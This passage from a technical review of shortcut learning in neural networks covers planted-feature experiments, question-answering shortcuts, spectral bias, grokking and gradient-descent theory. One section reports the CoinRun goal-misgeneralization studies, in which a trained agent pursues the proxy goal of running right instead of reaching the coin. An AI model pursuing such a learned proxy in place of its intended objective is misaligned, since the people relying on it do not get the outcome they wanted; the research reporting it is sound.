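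In one of the main settings, the networks trained on 3,200 examples, with a core predictivity of 0.9 and a shortcut predictivity of 0.85, and the shortcut was amplified 64 times as much as the core feature. The core feature alone gives 90 per cent accuracy and the best combination of the two gives only about 90.7 per cent, so an ideal classifier gains little from the shortcut. The ideal classifier's reliance on the shortcut is about −0.67. A network that followed both features equally would have a reliance of zero, and so a bias of 0.67. The paper shows one example network with a bias of 0.53, which would still rely slightly more on the core feature. A positive bias therefore means that a network relies on the shortcut too much, though it may still rely more on the core feature.

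When the features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the one with greater amplification. With enough amplification, they could rely more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive. They also relied more on a shallow feature than on a deeply nested one of the same amplitude.

Hermann and colleagues then kept the data fixed and varied the network. At the settings above, the bias grew as they added layers. In a separate test, where the features were equally predictive but differed 32-fold in amplification, networks with either of two common nonlinearities were more biased than a network with none. A single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce a bias, while linear networks had little, and Hermann and colleagues offer a kernel-based theory of this difference. All of these networks were trained with squared error, so shortcuts can arise without cross-entropy, though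 cross-entropy may make them worse.

They repeated the test with pictures, using ResNet-18, a common convolutional network. Each picture contained a circle and a square at random positions, and their colours encoded the shortcut and the core feature. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's size relative to the square. When the circle was four times as large, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive. This may help to explain why backgrounds so often become shortcuts.

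### Question answering

Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, applied the design to language models that answer questions about a passage. They considered three shortcuts: look in the first sentence, look in the sentence that shares the longest run of words with the question, or pick the only phrase of the right type, such as the only date. They trained the models on questions for which all three shortcuts worked, then tested them on questions for which only one did.

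BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with different pretraining, did best when the answer was in the first sentence. They also scored better on questions where one of the other shortcuts worked than on questions where none did, so they had learned a mixture of shortcuts. On multiple-choice questions, the models ended up choosing options that contained a particular word over options that shared the most words with the passage and question.

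To measure how learnable each shortcut was, the researchers trained models on questions for which only that shortcut worked. They fed in the data in growing portions and added up the bits needed to encode the answers in each next portion. A lower total means that the model learned sooner. The totals, in thousands of bits, can be compared within a column but not between the two datasets:

| Shortcut | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | NaturalQuestions, BERT | NaturalQuestions, RoBERTa |
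|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Shared words | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Answer type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The first-sentence shortcut has the lowest total in three of the four columns. The exception is RoBERTa on SQuAD, where the shared-words shortcut has a lower total but the model still preferred the first-sentence shortcut when both worked. How easily a model learns each shortcut in isolation is therefore a good but imperfect guide to which one it prefers.

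The last experiment varied the share of training questions that contradicted a shortcut. It then compared BERT's scores on questions that fitted the shortcut and questions that contradicted it. The scores were equal when the contradicting share was 70 per cent for the first-sentence shortcut, 80 per cent for the telltale word and 90 per cent for word overlap in multiple choice. For shared words and answer type, a gap remained at almost every share. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that the more learnable a shortcut is, the fewer contradicting examples are needed to keep a model from relying on it, but they cite earlier work on grammatical tasks that found the opposite.

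Equal scores may be the wrong target, because a question whose answer shares many words with the passage could be easier for any reader, even one that uses no shortcut. With four options, random guessing is wrong 75 per cent of the time, so when 90 per cent of questions contradict the overlap rule, the rule does worse than chance. Training on such data rewards a model for avoiding options with high overlap, which is a new bias.

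### The agent that went right

Similar failures occur in reinforcement learning, where a network called an agent chooses actions and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still dodged enemies and obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

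An agent can also pick up coins by accident on its way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up study, a trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, but a program that kept moving right and jumped at random got it in 55.50 per cent. The coin seems to have had little influence on the agent's route.

Instead of "go right", the agent could have learned the shortcut "go to the wall where levels end". Langosco and colleagues tested which it had learned by making the wall passable. The agent went through it and kept moving right all 114 times it reached the wall. The critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward, had learned a different shortcut from the same experience. Its estimates peaked just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no measurable difference to them.

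Fairly little contrary evidence was enough to change the agent's behaviour. Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate replication, agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. The shortcut was harder to remove in a maze version, where agents trained with the reward near one corner kept using the corner as a guide unless the area containing the reward was quite large.

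Another maze experiment tested whether an agent would follow colour or shape. The agent, trained to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time, consistent with the preference for colour in still pictures. In CoinRun, the agent clearly preferred going right to finding the coin. Langosco and colleagues suspect that going right is easier to learn, but they did not measure the difficulty of the two separately, so the experiment does not establish that simplicity caused the preference.

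### Which architectures take shortcuts most readily

In *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, Suhail and Sethi (2025) added a white 4-by-4-pixel patch to images from four standard datasets, placing it in a different position for each class. They then compared accuracy on test images with and without the patches. Without the patches, accuracy fell most for vision transformers, less for fully connected networks, and least for convolutional networks. Higher learning rates made the drop in accuracy larger.

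The ranking may be specific to this cue, because position was the shortcut and vision transformers usually receive a code for the position of each part of the image. The results in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers (Student Abstract)* (Suhail, Goel and Sethi, 2026) show that transformers without these codes did almost as well as convolutional networks. The paper's summary contradicts this by naming transformers without the codes as especially prone to the shortcut.

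Texture cues produce a different ranking of architectures. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small networks on handwritten digits filled with textures that always matched the digit. When they then swapped the textures, a convolutional network named the right digit 3.2 per cent of the time and an attention-based network 48.0 per cent. On simple shapes with a highly predictive texture, both kinds of network failed. The convolutional network was right 5.6 per cent of the time and a small vision transformer 3.8 per cent.

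In Paren's comparison, the transformer coped better than the fully connected network with unreliable labels but worse with long parities. But the transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and the two networks were trained with different learning rates and regularisation, so the difference may not come from the architecture alone. None of these comparisons supports a general ranking.

### Do planted features resemble natural ones?

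These experiments show that networks can prefer one feature to another when both are equally reliable, and sometimes when the preferred feature is less reliable. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary data. A planted cue such as a white patch looks the same in every image, while a natural background varies and may overlap with the object in colour or texture. Experimenters also tend to choose cues that are easy to detect.

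Hermann and colleagues also used more natural images, from Waterbirds, a dataset of real birds pasted onto real backgrounds of land or water. The type of bird gave the right label 99 per cent of the time. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on images where bird and background disagreed fell far more than it would for an optimal classifier. They concluded that the background must be more available than the bird. On its own, this inference would be circular, because availability is also meant to explain the fall in accuracy.

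They then tested this by changing the background's availability directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background or turning the background grey all raised accuracy on the conflicting images. Similar changes also affected a network already trained on ImageNet. This is good evidence that availability matters for natural features, although the pairing of birds with backgrounds was still artificial.

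Park and colleagues laid textures over photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes of object, and varied how often the texture matched the object. In one experiment they trained whole networks. In another they took fixed features, mostly from networks trained earlier on other images, and trained only a simple classifier on top. The table gives the share of answers that matched the object or the texture when the two disagreed:

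| Texture matches object in training | Whole network: object | Whole network: texture | Fixed features: object | Fixed features: texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (chance) | 30.5% | 6.8% | 56.9% | 4.9% |
| 50% | 15.4% | 55.8% | 50.8% | 18.3% |
| 75% | 8.8% | 74.7% | 44.9% | 29.3% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 11.4% | 85.5% |

In the 75 per cent row, the object always indicated the correct label and the texture indicated the wrong one a quarter of the time, yet the whole networks mostly followed the texture. They recognised the objects poorly even when the texture was useless, so they may have followed the texture partly because they had failed to learn the harder feature. Using the fixed features, which made the objects easier to recognise, greatly reduced reliance on the texture. A feature's availability therefore depends on what a network has already learned as well as on the image.

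To measure availability in data that nobody has manipulated, researchers would need a method that doesn't rely on planted features. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) proposes one such method, which scores a candidate feature by how closely its labels align with the patterns that a given network learns fastest.

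## Measurements of what is learned first during training

Most experiments with planted features examine a network only after training. Researchers can also save checkpoints of the weights during training and measure what function each one computes. They usually find that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones. This order would help explain shortcuts if training tended to stop at the simple patterns, but a network may also go on to learn the complex ones.

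### Slow waves before fast waves

Suppose a network has to learn

*y* = sin(2π*x*) + sin(20π*x*)

for *x* between 0 and 1. The first wave completes one cycle over that range and the second completes ten. The target is about 1.99 at *x* = 0.225, where the fast wave peaks, and about −0.01 at *x* = 0.275, where it bottoms out. A network that has learned only the slow wave outputs 0.99 at both points. Its mean squared error is 0.5, half that of a network that always outputs zero, so there is still plenty of error left to reduce.

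Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, trained a six-layer network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies from 5 to 50. Every 100 training steps, they split the network's output into waves and compared the height of each with its height in the target. The network learned the low frequencies first, a tendency they called spectral bias. This happened even when the highest-frequency wave was ten times as tall as the lowest-frequency one, so the network was not simply fitting the largest part of the error first.

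One reason they suggest is that the size of a network's weights limits how steeply its output can change, and the weights grow only gradually during training. Small random changes to the trained weights also damaged the high frequencies more than the low ones.

The shape of the data also affects how easily a network learns fast waves. Rahaman and colleagues found that a network learned them more easily when the inputs lay on a flower-shaped curve instead of a circle, and more easily still when the flower had more petals. A wave that changes quickly along such a curve can change slowly across the plane that contains it. The flower shape also helped when the network only had to classify points by whether the wave was above a threshold. In that task, a fast wave produces many separate positive regions, so the difficulty depends on where the regions lie as well as on how many there are.

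Learning low frequencies first can be an advantage. In another experiment, the researchers added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits. The network came close to the true labels after about 200 steps and only later fitted the noise. If the high-frequency part had been the real rule, stopping training at that point would have left it unlearned.

Networks do not always learn low frequencies before high ones. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) shows that two-layer networks without bias terms (constants normally added inside each unit) cannot represent odd frequencies, including some low ones. With bias terms, they learn odd frequencies about as fast as even ones. *On understanding and overcoming spectral biases of deep neural network learning methods* (2025) cites work that found the low-first order with quasi-Newton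 optimisers too, which differ from plain gradient descent by also using estimates of how the slope of the loss changes.

### How much a linear classifier explains

Breaking a function into waves is impractical for images with thousands of pixels. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, instead compared a network's answers with those of a linear classifier, which adds up weighted pixel values and applies one threshold. They used mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If *F* is the network's answer, *L* the linear classifier's answer and *Y* the label, the share of the network's performance that the linear classifier explains is

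[*I*(*F*; *Y*) − *I*(*F*; *Y* | *L*)] / *I*(*F*; *Y*).

The second term is the information about the label that the network's answer adds once the linear classifier's answer is known. The share is 1 if the network's answer adds none.

The researchers calculated this share when the network first performed as well as the linear classifier. Their control was a classifier that performed equally well but made its errors at random.

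| Task | Accuracy of linear classifier | Share explained by linear classifier | Share explained by control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0–4 or 5–9 | 87% | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, animals or objects | 75% | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| CIFAR-10, first or last five classes | 58% | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| Synthetic data with a wavy boundary | 80% | 0.74 | 0.27 |

The paper's main text gives 0.80 and 0.31 for the other CIFAR-10 task. The table uses the appendix's values instead, which are probably right because a control with only 58 per cent accuracy should explain almost nothing.

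In every task, the linear classifier explains much more of the network's early performance than the control does, but the paper's phrase "almost all" somewhat overstates shares of 0.74 to 0.80. On the third task, the researchers also trained the linear classifier to imitate the network's answers, so close agreement is less surprising. The network can also agree with a linear classifier on the data without having a straight decision boundary. Nakkiran and colleagues show an example where the boundary was very irregular away from the training points.

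The same study is good evidence that a network can learn a simple rule first and still learn more later. On the third task, where the linear classifier reached only 58 per cent, an 18-layer network eventually exceeded 90 per cent. Networks also kept what they had learned early. The amount of their performance that the linear classifier explained levelled off but did not shrink, even when training continued until the network fitted every training example.

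### Averages before finer detail

Researchers can also describe the order of learning by which statistical properties of the data a network uses. The simplest are the mean and variance of each pixel's brightness within a class. Covariances are the next simplest and measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Finer statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, made imitations of CIFAR-10. The crudest matched only the mean and covariance of each class, and its images looked like coloured noise. They used two image generators to make two more realistic versions. They then trained copies of ResNet-18 from the same starting weights on each version and on the real photographs, and tested every copy on real photographs. The copy trained on the crudest imitation matched the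 one trained on real photographs for about 50 steps. The copies trained on the more realistic versions matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps. A network pretrained on ImageNet showed the same pattern.

These results can occur without the network's function becoming more complex. The researchers also trained a single artificial neuron, whose decision boundary is always a straight line, so its complexity, measured by the number of linear pieces, stayed constant throughout training. The line still depended first only on the class averages, then on the covariances as well, and finally on finer statistics.

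In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024), Belrose, Pope and colleagues trained networks on real images and tested them on altered ones. They edited pictures of one class to give them the averages and covariances of another, while changing the pixels as little as possible. After 1,024 training steps, a convolutional network assigned over 40 per cent of the edited CIFAR-10 pictures to the new class, compared with 10 per cent expected by chance. The effect faded as training continued to 65,536 steps. Accuracy on artificial images that matched a class only in its averages and covariances also rose early and then fell, often below chance.

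This loss can be consistent with the finding that networks keep what they learn early, because the two studies tested different things. A network can keep classifying the same real photographs correctly while relying on new evidence in them. Testing it on images without that evidence reveals the change.

### Language models in pretraining

Language models learn by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word. Belrose and colleagues tested checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have from 14 million to 12 billion weights, on two kinds of nonsense text. In one, they drew each token at random according to its overall frequency, and in the other, each token depended only on the one before it. The models' predictions of both kinds reached an early peak after 64 to 256 training steps, sooner for the first kind than for the second. The predictions got worse until about step 1,024, then improved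 beyond the early peak, probably because the models had learned to pick up patterns from the text they were given.

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, found a similar order in 1,418 checkpoints, including some from models that are not transformers. The models' predictions first tracked the frequency of single words, then of two-word sequences, and so on up to five-word sequences. A word's frequency, how often it follows the previous four words, and how close it is in meaning to its context together explained up to 98 per cent of the variation in predictions, and always at least half after the first few training steps.

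Smaller models stayed closer to single-word frequency. Even late in training, models gave common words more probability than the five-word sequences justified. These findings are correlational, and word frequency is useful for prediction anyway, so they do not show that the early pattern held back later learning.

The order in which models learn things does not seem to come from the order of the training text. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) rearranged the training data of small models, for instance by the age at which children learn the words, and found no new phases of training.

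In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. They predicted each model's choices from three features: which name was more common in the training text, which came first in the question, and which country was larger. They measured how much worse the predictions became without each feature. In models with 163 million weights, name frequency mattered most early in training, then position, then the true answer.

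The causal evidence for the first phase is fairly strong. When the researchers selected text that mentioned the countries about equally often, the frequency phase became much weaker and the models learned the task sooner. But this selection also changes the text's subject matter, which could account for some of the difference.

### Low-frequency shortcuts in texture tasks

In some image tasks, trained networks still depend on coarse patterns when finer ones would give better accuracy. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied images such as tissue slides, textiles and ground surfaces, where fine repeated detail identifies the class. They removed the lowest frequencies, which carry gradual changes such as shading, from both training and test images, and trained new networks from scratch. Accuracy rose by up to 10 per cent on similar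 images, but by only 0.6 per cent on CIFAR-10, where objects have distinctive shapes.

The low frequencies had evidently kept the networks from fully using the fine detail. This is consistent with networks learning a simple rule even when a complex one would do better, here in real images rather than synthetic data. Without figures for training accuracy, it is hard to tell whether the original networks failed to fit the finer pattern or fitted the training set in a way that did not generalize.

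Removing low frequencies improved accuracy on foggy images by up to 40 per cent, but fog mostly alters low frequencies, so the procedure also removes much of the fog. Two tests on photographs with new kinds of background, where accuracy rose by 4 and 8 per cent, provide better evidence.

These results concern the frequency of the image, whereas spectral bias concerns the frequency of the function, or how quickly the network's output changes with its input. A network can respond gradually to a fine texture or abruptly to overall brightness. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, 2021) measured function frequency in networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and found that the two kinds of frequency are connected, since spectral bias is sensitive to the low frequencies that dominate natural images. But Şirin and colleagues measured networks after training, so their results do not establish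 that the networks favoured coarse patterns because they learned them first.

### Grokking

In some tasks, networks learn the general rule long after they have fit their training examples. Suppose a network has to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. It trains on some of the 9,409 possible sums and is tested on the rest. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, found that on small tasks of this kind a network could fit all its training examples while doing no better than chance on new ones. With much more training, it could reach perfect accuracy on the new ones too. They called this delayed generalisation "grokking" and found that smaller datasets needed more training before it happened.

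Grokking shows that a network can keep learning after its training loss has flattened. The network memorises the training answers before it learns the rule, so grokking is not an example of moving from a simple rule to a complex one. Memorisation is the more complex solution by description length, because writing out the answers to half of the sums takes about 31,000 bits, while the rule fits in a line.

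Weight decay, a setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, is a common explanation for why training continues to change a network when almost no error remains. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) describes earlier work in which a network quickly forms a memorising solution and slowly forms a general one that needs smaller weights. Weight decay then favours the general solution, even though both fit the training data.

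*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) varied weight decay in arithmetic modulo 97, with ten runs at each setting:

| Weight decay | Runs that generalised |
|---|---|
| 0.001 and 0.01 | 0 of 10 at each |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 1.0 | 10 of 10 at each |
| 2.0 | 3 of 10 |
| 5.0 | 0 of 10 |

Generalisation came about six times sooner at 1.0 than at 0.1. The runs at 0.01 may have failed to generalise only because they were too short. The paper's theory predicts a delay ten times as long as at 0.1, and the weights in those runs had already begun to shrink. At 5.0, the pressure to shrink the weights was apparently too strong for the network to learn the task.

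Papers disagree about whether weight decay determines if grokking happens or only when it happens. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) concludes that weight decay determines both. It also estimates that doubling the share of examples used for training cuts the delay to about a quarter, while doubling weight decay cuts it to about two-thirds. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) finds, in a model simple enough to solve mathematically, that weight decay changes the delay and the final accuracy but does not determine whether grokking happens. That model does not have to learn which features are useful, so the result may not apply to networks that do.

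Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic and outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it in networks trained on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic-like tasks. They attribute the delayed generalisation to a difference in how training and test error depend on the overall size of the weights. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, observed grokking in linear regression and induced it on algorithmic tasks by adding irrelevant inputs.

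### When training goes beyond the simple pattern

The first condition is that the simple pattern leaves some error. A network that has learned only the slow wave still has half its error left, and a linear classifier misclassifies 42 per cent of the examples in the harder CIFAR-10 task. If the simple rule classifies every training example correctly, little gradient remains for learning anything else. Weight decay can still change the solution, but it favours small weights, and a shortcut may need smaller weights than the intended rule.

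Even when error remains, a network will not learn a task that is too rare in the data. Chan and colleagues trained their small models on 1.1 billion tokens and varied the share that consisted of correct comparisons between countries. With none or 0.01 per cent (about 110,000 tokens), the models never learned to compare. With 0.1 per cent, they began to learn after about 2,500 steps. With 1 per cent, they began within 1,000 steps and skipped the position phase. According to *Slower Generalization, Faster Memorization* (2026), studies of grokking often find a similar threshold, a minimum amount of data below which networks do not generalise and above which more data makes them generalise faster.

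Model size seems to matter as well. Chan and colleagues ran the same test on checkpoints of OLMo-2, a family of openly released models trained on ordinary text. The models with 1 and 7 billion weights kept choosing by position. The 13-billion-weight model began to compare areas correctly after about a trillion tokens, and the 32-billion-weight model after about 400 billion. They varied the data only in their small models, so the OLMo-2 results show a consistent pattern but don't test its cause.

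The smaller models look more like networks that have found no working rule than networks that have settled on a successful shortcut. Choosing by position was right exactly half the time, because the test presented every pair in both orders. The models had earlier tended to choose the more common name, which was better than chance for country area because larger countries tend to be mentioned more, yet they stopped doing so.

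In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained small transformers on data where a shortcut gave the right answer for 90 per cent of examples. Two-layer models with two attention heads eventually learned the true rule in 77 per cent of runs, while one-layer models almost always kept using the shortcut.

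## Theory of gradient descent: how an early feature holds back later ones

Networks usually learn simple patterns first, but they can still learn other features later. An early feature becomes a shortcut only if learning it also slows the learning of other features. Gradient descent can have this effect even in a linear classifier with two inputs, which is simple enough to work through in full.

### A linear classifier with two features

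Suppose the label *y* is +1 or −1, and each example consists of two numbers, 4*y* and *y*. Both predict the label perfectly and differ only in amplitude. The classifier multiplies them by the weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, adds the results, and answers +1 if the total is positive. Its score for the correct label is the same on every example:

*m* = 4*w*₁ + *w*₂.

The cross-entropy loss is log(1 + *e*^(−*m*)). With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

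d*w*₁/d*t* = 4*g* and d*w*₂/d*t* = *g*, where *g* = 1/(1 + *e*^*m*).

Here *g* is one minus the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label. It scales the gradient for both features, because both appear in the same examples.

If both weights start at zero, *w*₁ is always four times *w*₂. The classifier multiplies each weight by its feature, and the first feature is also four times as large as the second, so it contributes 16 times as much to the score. This is 16/17 of the total, or 94 per cent.

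At the start, the score is 0 and *g* is 0.5. By the time the score reaches 4, *g* has fallen to about 0.018 and *w*₂ is only 0.24. If the model had trained on the smaller feature alone, *w*₂ would have reached 1.17 in the same time, so the larger feature has slowed the smaller one's growth as well as growing faster itself. If the two features disagree on a test example, the larger one determines the prediction, because its contribution to the score is 3.76 in size, against 0.24 for the smaller one.

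Further training raises the score but not the smaller feature's share of it. The score also rises very slowly later in training, taking about 52 times as long to reach 8 as to reach 4.

### When the classes overlap

This imbalance survives long training only because the features separate the classes perfectly. On separable data, doubling all the weights of a correct classifier always lowers the loss, so no finite set of weights is best. Many ratios of weights can bring the loss towards zero, and the path training takes from the starting point determines which ratio the classifier ends up with.

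If the classes overlap, some examples stay on the wrong side of the decision boundary, and larger weights eventually raise the loss on those examples more than they lower it on the rest. The loss is therefore lowest at finite weights. Multiplying a feature by four does not change the decisions at that minimum, because dividing its weight by four gives the same score on every example. The feature's amplitude affects only how long training takes to reach the minimum. This agrees with the experiments of Hermann and colleagues, whose linear networks showed little shortcut bias on overlapping classes.

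A penalty on large weights removes this indifference, since a feature with a large amplitude can have the same effect on the output with a smaller weight. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) study linear regression with a ridge penalty, which adds the sum of the squared weights, multiplied by a constant λ, to the loss. In their data, the label depends only on a core feature, which is correlated with a spurious feature. To measure reliance on the spurious feature, they replace the core feature of each example with an unrelated one and calculate the covariance between the model's new output and the original label.

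This covariance is zero on average without the penalty, provided there are more examples than inputs. As λ grows, it rises and then falls. For example, suppose the core and spurious features are single numbers with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, the label equals the core feature, and data are unlimited. The covariance is then 0 for λ = 0, 0.20 for λ = 0.1, 0.25 for λ = 1 and 0.07 for λ = 10. A moderate penalty spreads the weight over both features, because two small weights have a lower sum of squares than one large weight. A very strong penalty shrinks every weight towards zero.

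Bombari and Mondelli prove that, given enough examples and some conditions on the data, the penalty that performs best on i.i.d. test data lies in a range where reliance on the spurious feature increases with the penalty. A developer who tunes the penalty on such data will therefore choose a model that relies on the spurious feature to some extent.

They also analyse networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights stay at their random starting values. If such a network has far more hidden units than training examples, it behaves like ridge regression with a positive penalty, even when the developer sets none. This built-in penalty depends on the nonlinearity. It was about 0.05 for tanh, a common S-shaped function, and 0.005 for a nearly linear one. Only the tanh network relied noticeably on the spurious feature without an explicit penalty.

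Two-layer networks with both layers trained also relied on spurious features when the penalty was close to zero. The theory does not strictly cover them, because it assumes the first layer stays fixed. It also reduces the network to a linear model, so it cannot describe a choice between a linear feature and a nonlinear one.

### Adding a layer

Extra layers can widen the gap between features. Suppose each feature in the first example passes through two weights in a row, all starting at 0.1, so that the product of the two replaces *w*₁ or *w*₂. The gradient for each weight is now proportional to the other weight on its path. This makes the weights grow exponentially at first, with a growth rate proportional to the feature's amplitude. The table shows how much of a score of 4 comes from the smaller feature, whose amplitude stays at 1:

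| Amplitude of the larger feature | Smaller feature's part, one layer | Smaller feature's part, two layers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.02 |

The effect requires a separate path for each feature. In a fully connected linear network with one output and small starting weights, the extra layer leaves the 16-to-1 ratio roughly unchanged.

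Fully connected linear networks with several outputs can learn in stages, as Saxe and colleagues described in 2014, with the loss staying almost flat for long periods and then dropping suddenly. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) traces these stages to the correlations between inputs and outputs. The correlations can be split into independent directions, each with a strength *s*. When training starts from small random weights, the weights along each direction grow in proportion to *e*^(*st*), where *t* is training time. If the starting weights have size ε, those along the second-strongest direction are still of order ε^(1 − *s*₂/*s*₁) when those along the strongest reach order 1. For ε = 0.01 and a second direction a quarter as strong as the first, that is about 0.03.

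At this stage, the network computes a function that a single hidden unit could compute. Its weights are near a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Eventually the weights move far enough along one of these directions for the loss to drop again.

These stages delay the weaker directions but do not block them, because each direction accounts for its own part of the error, which remains until the network learns that direction. In the two-feature example, however, both features reduce the same error, so the larger one leaves little for the smaller one to correct. A shortcut lasts only if the features reduce the same error and the network learns one faster than the other.

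Zhang and colleagues extend the idea to other architectures by measuring simplicity as the number of hidden units, convolutional filters or attention heads that a function needs. However, stages in a loss curve do not prove that the data contain an easier feature, because the starting weights can also produce them. In a simplified attention model, the head with the largest starting weights grew fastest. Making all the directions in the data equally strong removed every plateau after the first in a linear network, but the attention model still had later plateaus.

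Their analysis of learning over time covers two-layer networks with squared error, very small steps and small starting weights. Larger random starting weights shorten the plateaus, and tanh networks need not follow the pattern. Less is known about deep networks that use ReLU, a common nonlinearity that replaces negative values with zero. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) prove that the fastest way out of the starting region favours a single direction in the deeper layers. They suggest that more stages come after this one, but their proof covers only the first.

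Learning one feature early can also help a network learn another. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, consider functions that depend on only a few of their *d* inputs. They define a function's "leap" as, roughly, the largest number of new inputs the network has to discover at once. They conjecture that, apart from logarithmic factors, learning time grows as *d*² for a leap of 1 or 2 and as *d* to the power of the leap for larger leaps.

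The product of three inputs, *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃, has a leap of 3. Adding the terms *x*₁ and *x*₁*x*₂ reduces the leap to 1, because learning each term helps the network learn the next. With 100 inputs, the conjectured training time falls from the order of a million to the order of ten thousand. Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks on certain Gaussian data. A simple feature can therefore help a network learn a complex one if it forms part of it, rather than hindering it as a replacement would.

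### Gradient starvation

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki et al., 2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where frequent features keep a network from learning rarer ones that are equally informative. A feature's frequency affects learning much as its amplitude does. Suppose one feature appears in every example and another, of the same size and reliability, appears in only a tenth of them. The rarer feature receives a gradient only from that tenth, and the common feature is already helping to classify those examples. In a linear classifier that starts from zero, the rarer feature's weight stays below a tenth of the common feature's weight.

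Tachet des Combes and colleagues also calculated how quickly the confidence of a network with one hidden layer grows for each class. If the inputs are equally large, the network reaches a given confidence on a class with 80 per cent of the examples in about a quarter of the time it takes on a class with 20 per cent. The calculation depends on strong assumptions. In its simplest form, each class consists of one repeated example, and examples from different classes activate different hidden units from the start of training. The first layer therefore already separates the classes, so the result cannot explain how a network learns features.

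*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) gives a two-dimensional example in which the classes form interlocking crescents. A ReLU network with 500 hidden units learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap that a straight line could pass through. With the shifted points, the network relied on only the horizontal coordinate, although its boundary ran very close to the points. Longer training, several common forms of regularisation, another optimiser and another architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

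Both boundaries fit the training points, so the network was not underfitting. The straight boundary might work better on new data if the horizontal coordinate remains reliable. Pezeshki and colleagues note that gradient starvation can also prevent overfitting.

Their formal definition assumes a very wide network whose weights barely move during training. In this setting, a feature is one of the independent directions in which changes to the weights alter the outputs on the training examples, and its strength is the size of that effect. A feature starves another if increasing its strength lowers the trained network's response to the other. Similarly, in the first column of results in the table above, raising the larger feature's amplitude from 2 to 4 cuts the smaller feature's part of the score from 0.80 to 0.24.

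Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in a binary classification task with cross-entropy loss and a small weight penalty, the stronger of two slightly coupled features holds back learning of the weaker one. Hermann and colleagues object that this notion of strength mixes predictivity with availability, so the stronger feature may simply be the more reliable one.

### The preference for large margins

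The lasting 4-to-1 ratio in the first example is an instance of a general result that Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier with cross-entropy on linearly separable data, the weights converge in direction to the max-margin solution. Of all the weights that give every example a score of at least 1, this solution has the smallest sum of squares.

Keeping the weights small favours features with large amplitudes. In the first example, reaching a score of 1 with the smaller feature alone requires a weight of 1, so the sum of squares is 1. With the larger feature alone, the weight is 0.25 and the sum of squares is 0.063. The best combination, with weights of 4/17 on the larger feature and 1/17 on the smaller, reduces the sum only slightly, to 0.059.

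Nagarajan and colleagues showed in 2021 that a max-margin classifier can give some weight to a shortcut even when a core feature predicts the label perfectly. This may do no harm, because the core feature can still outweigh the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) constructed a task in which the weight on the shortcut does cause harm.

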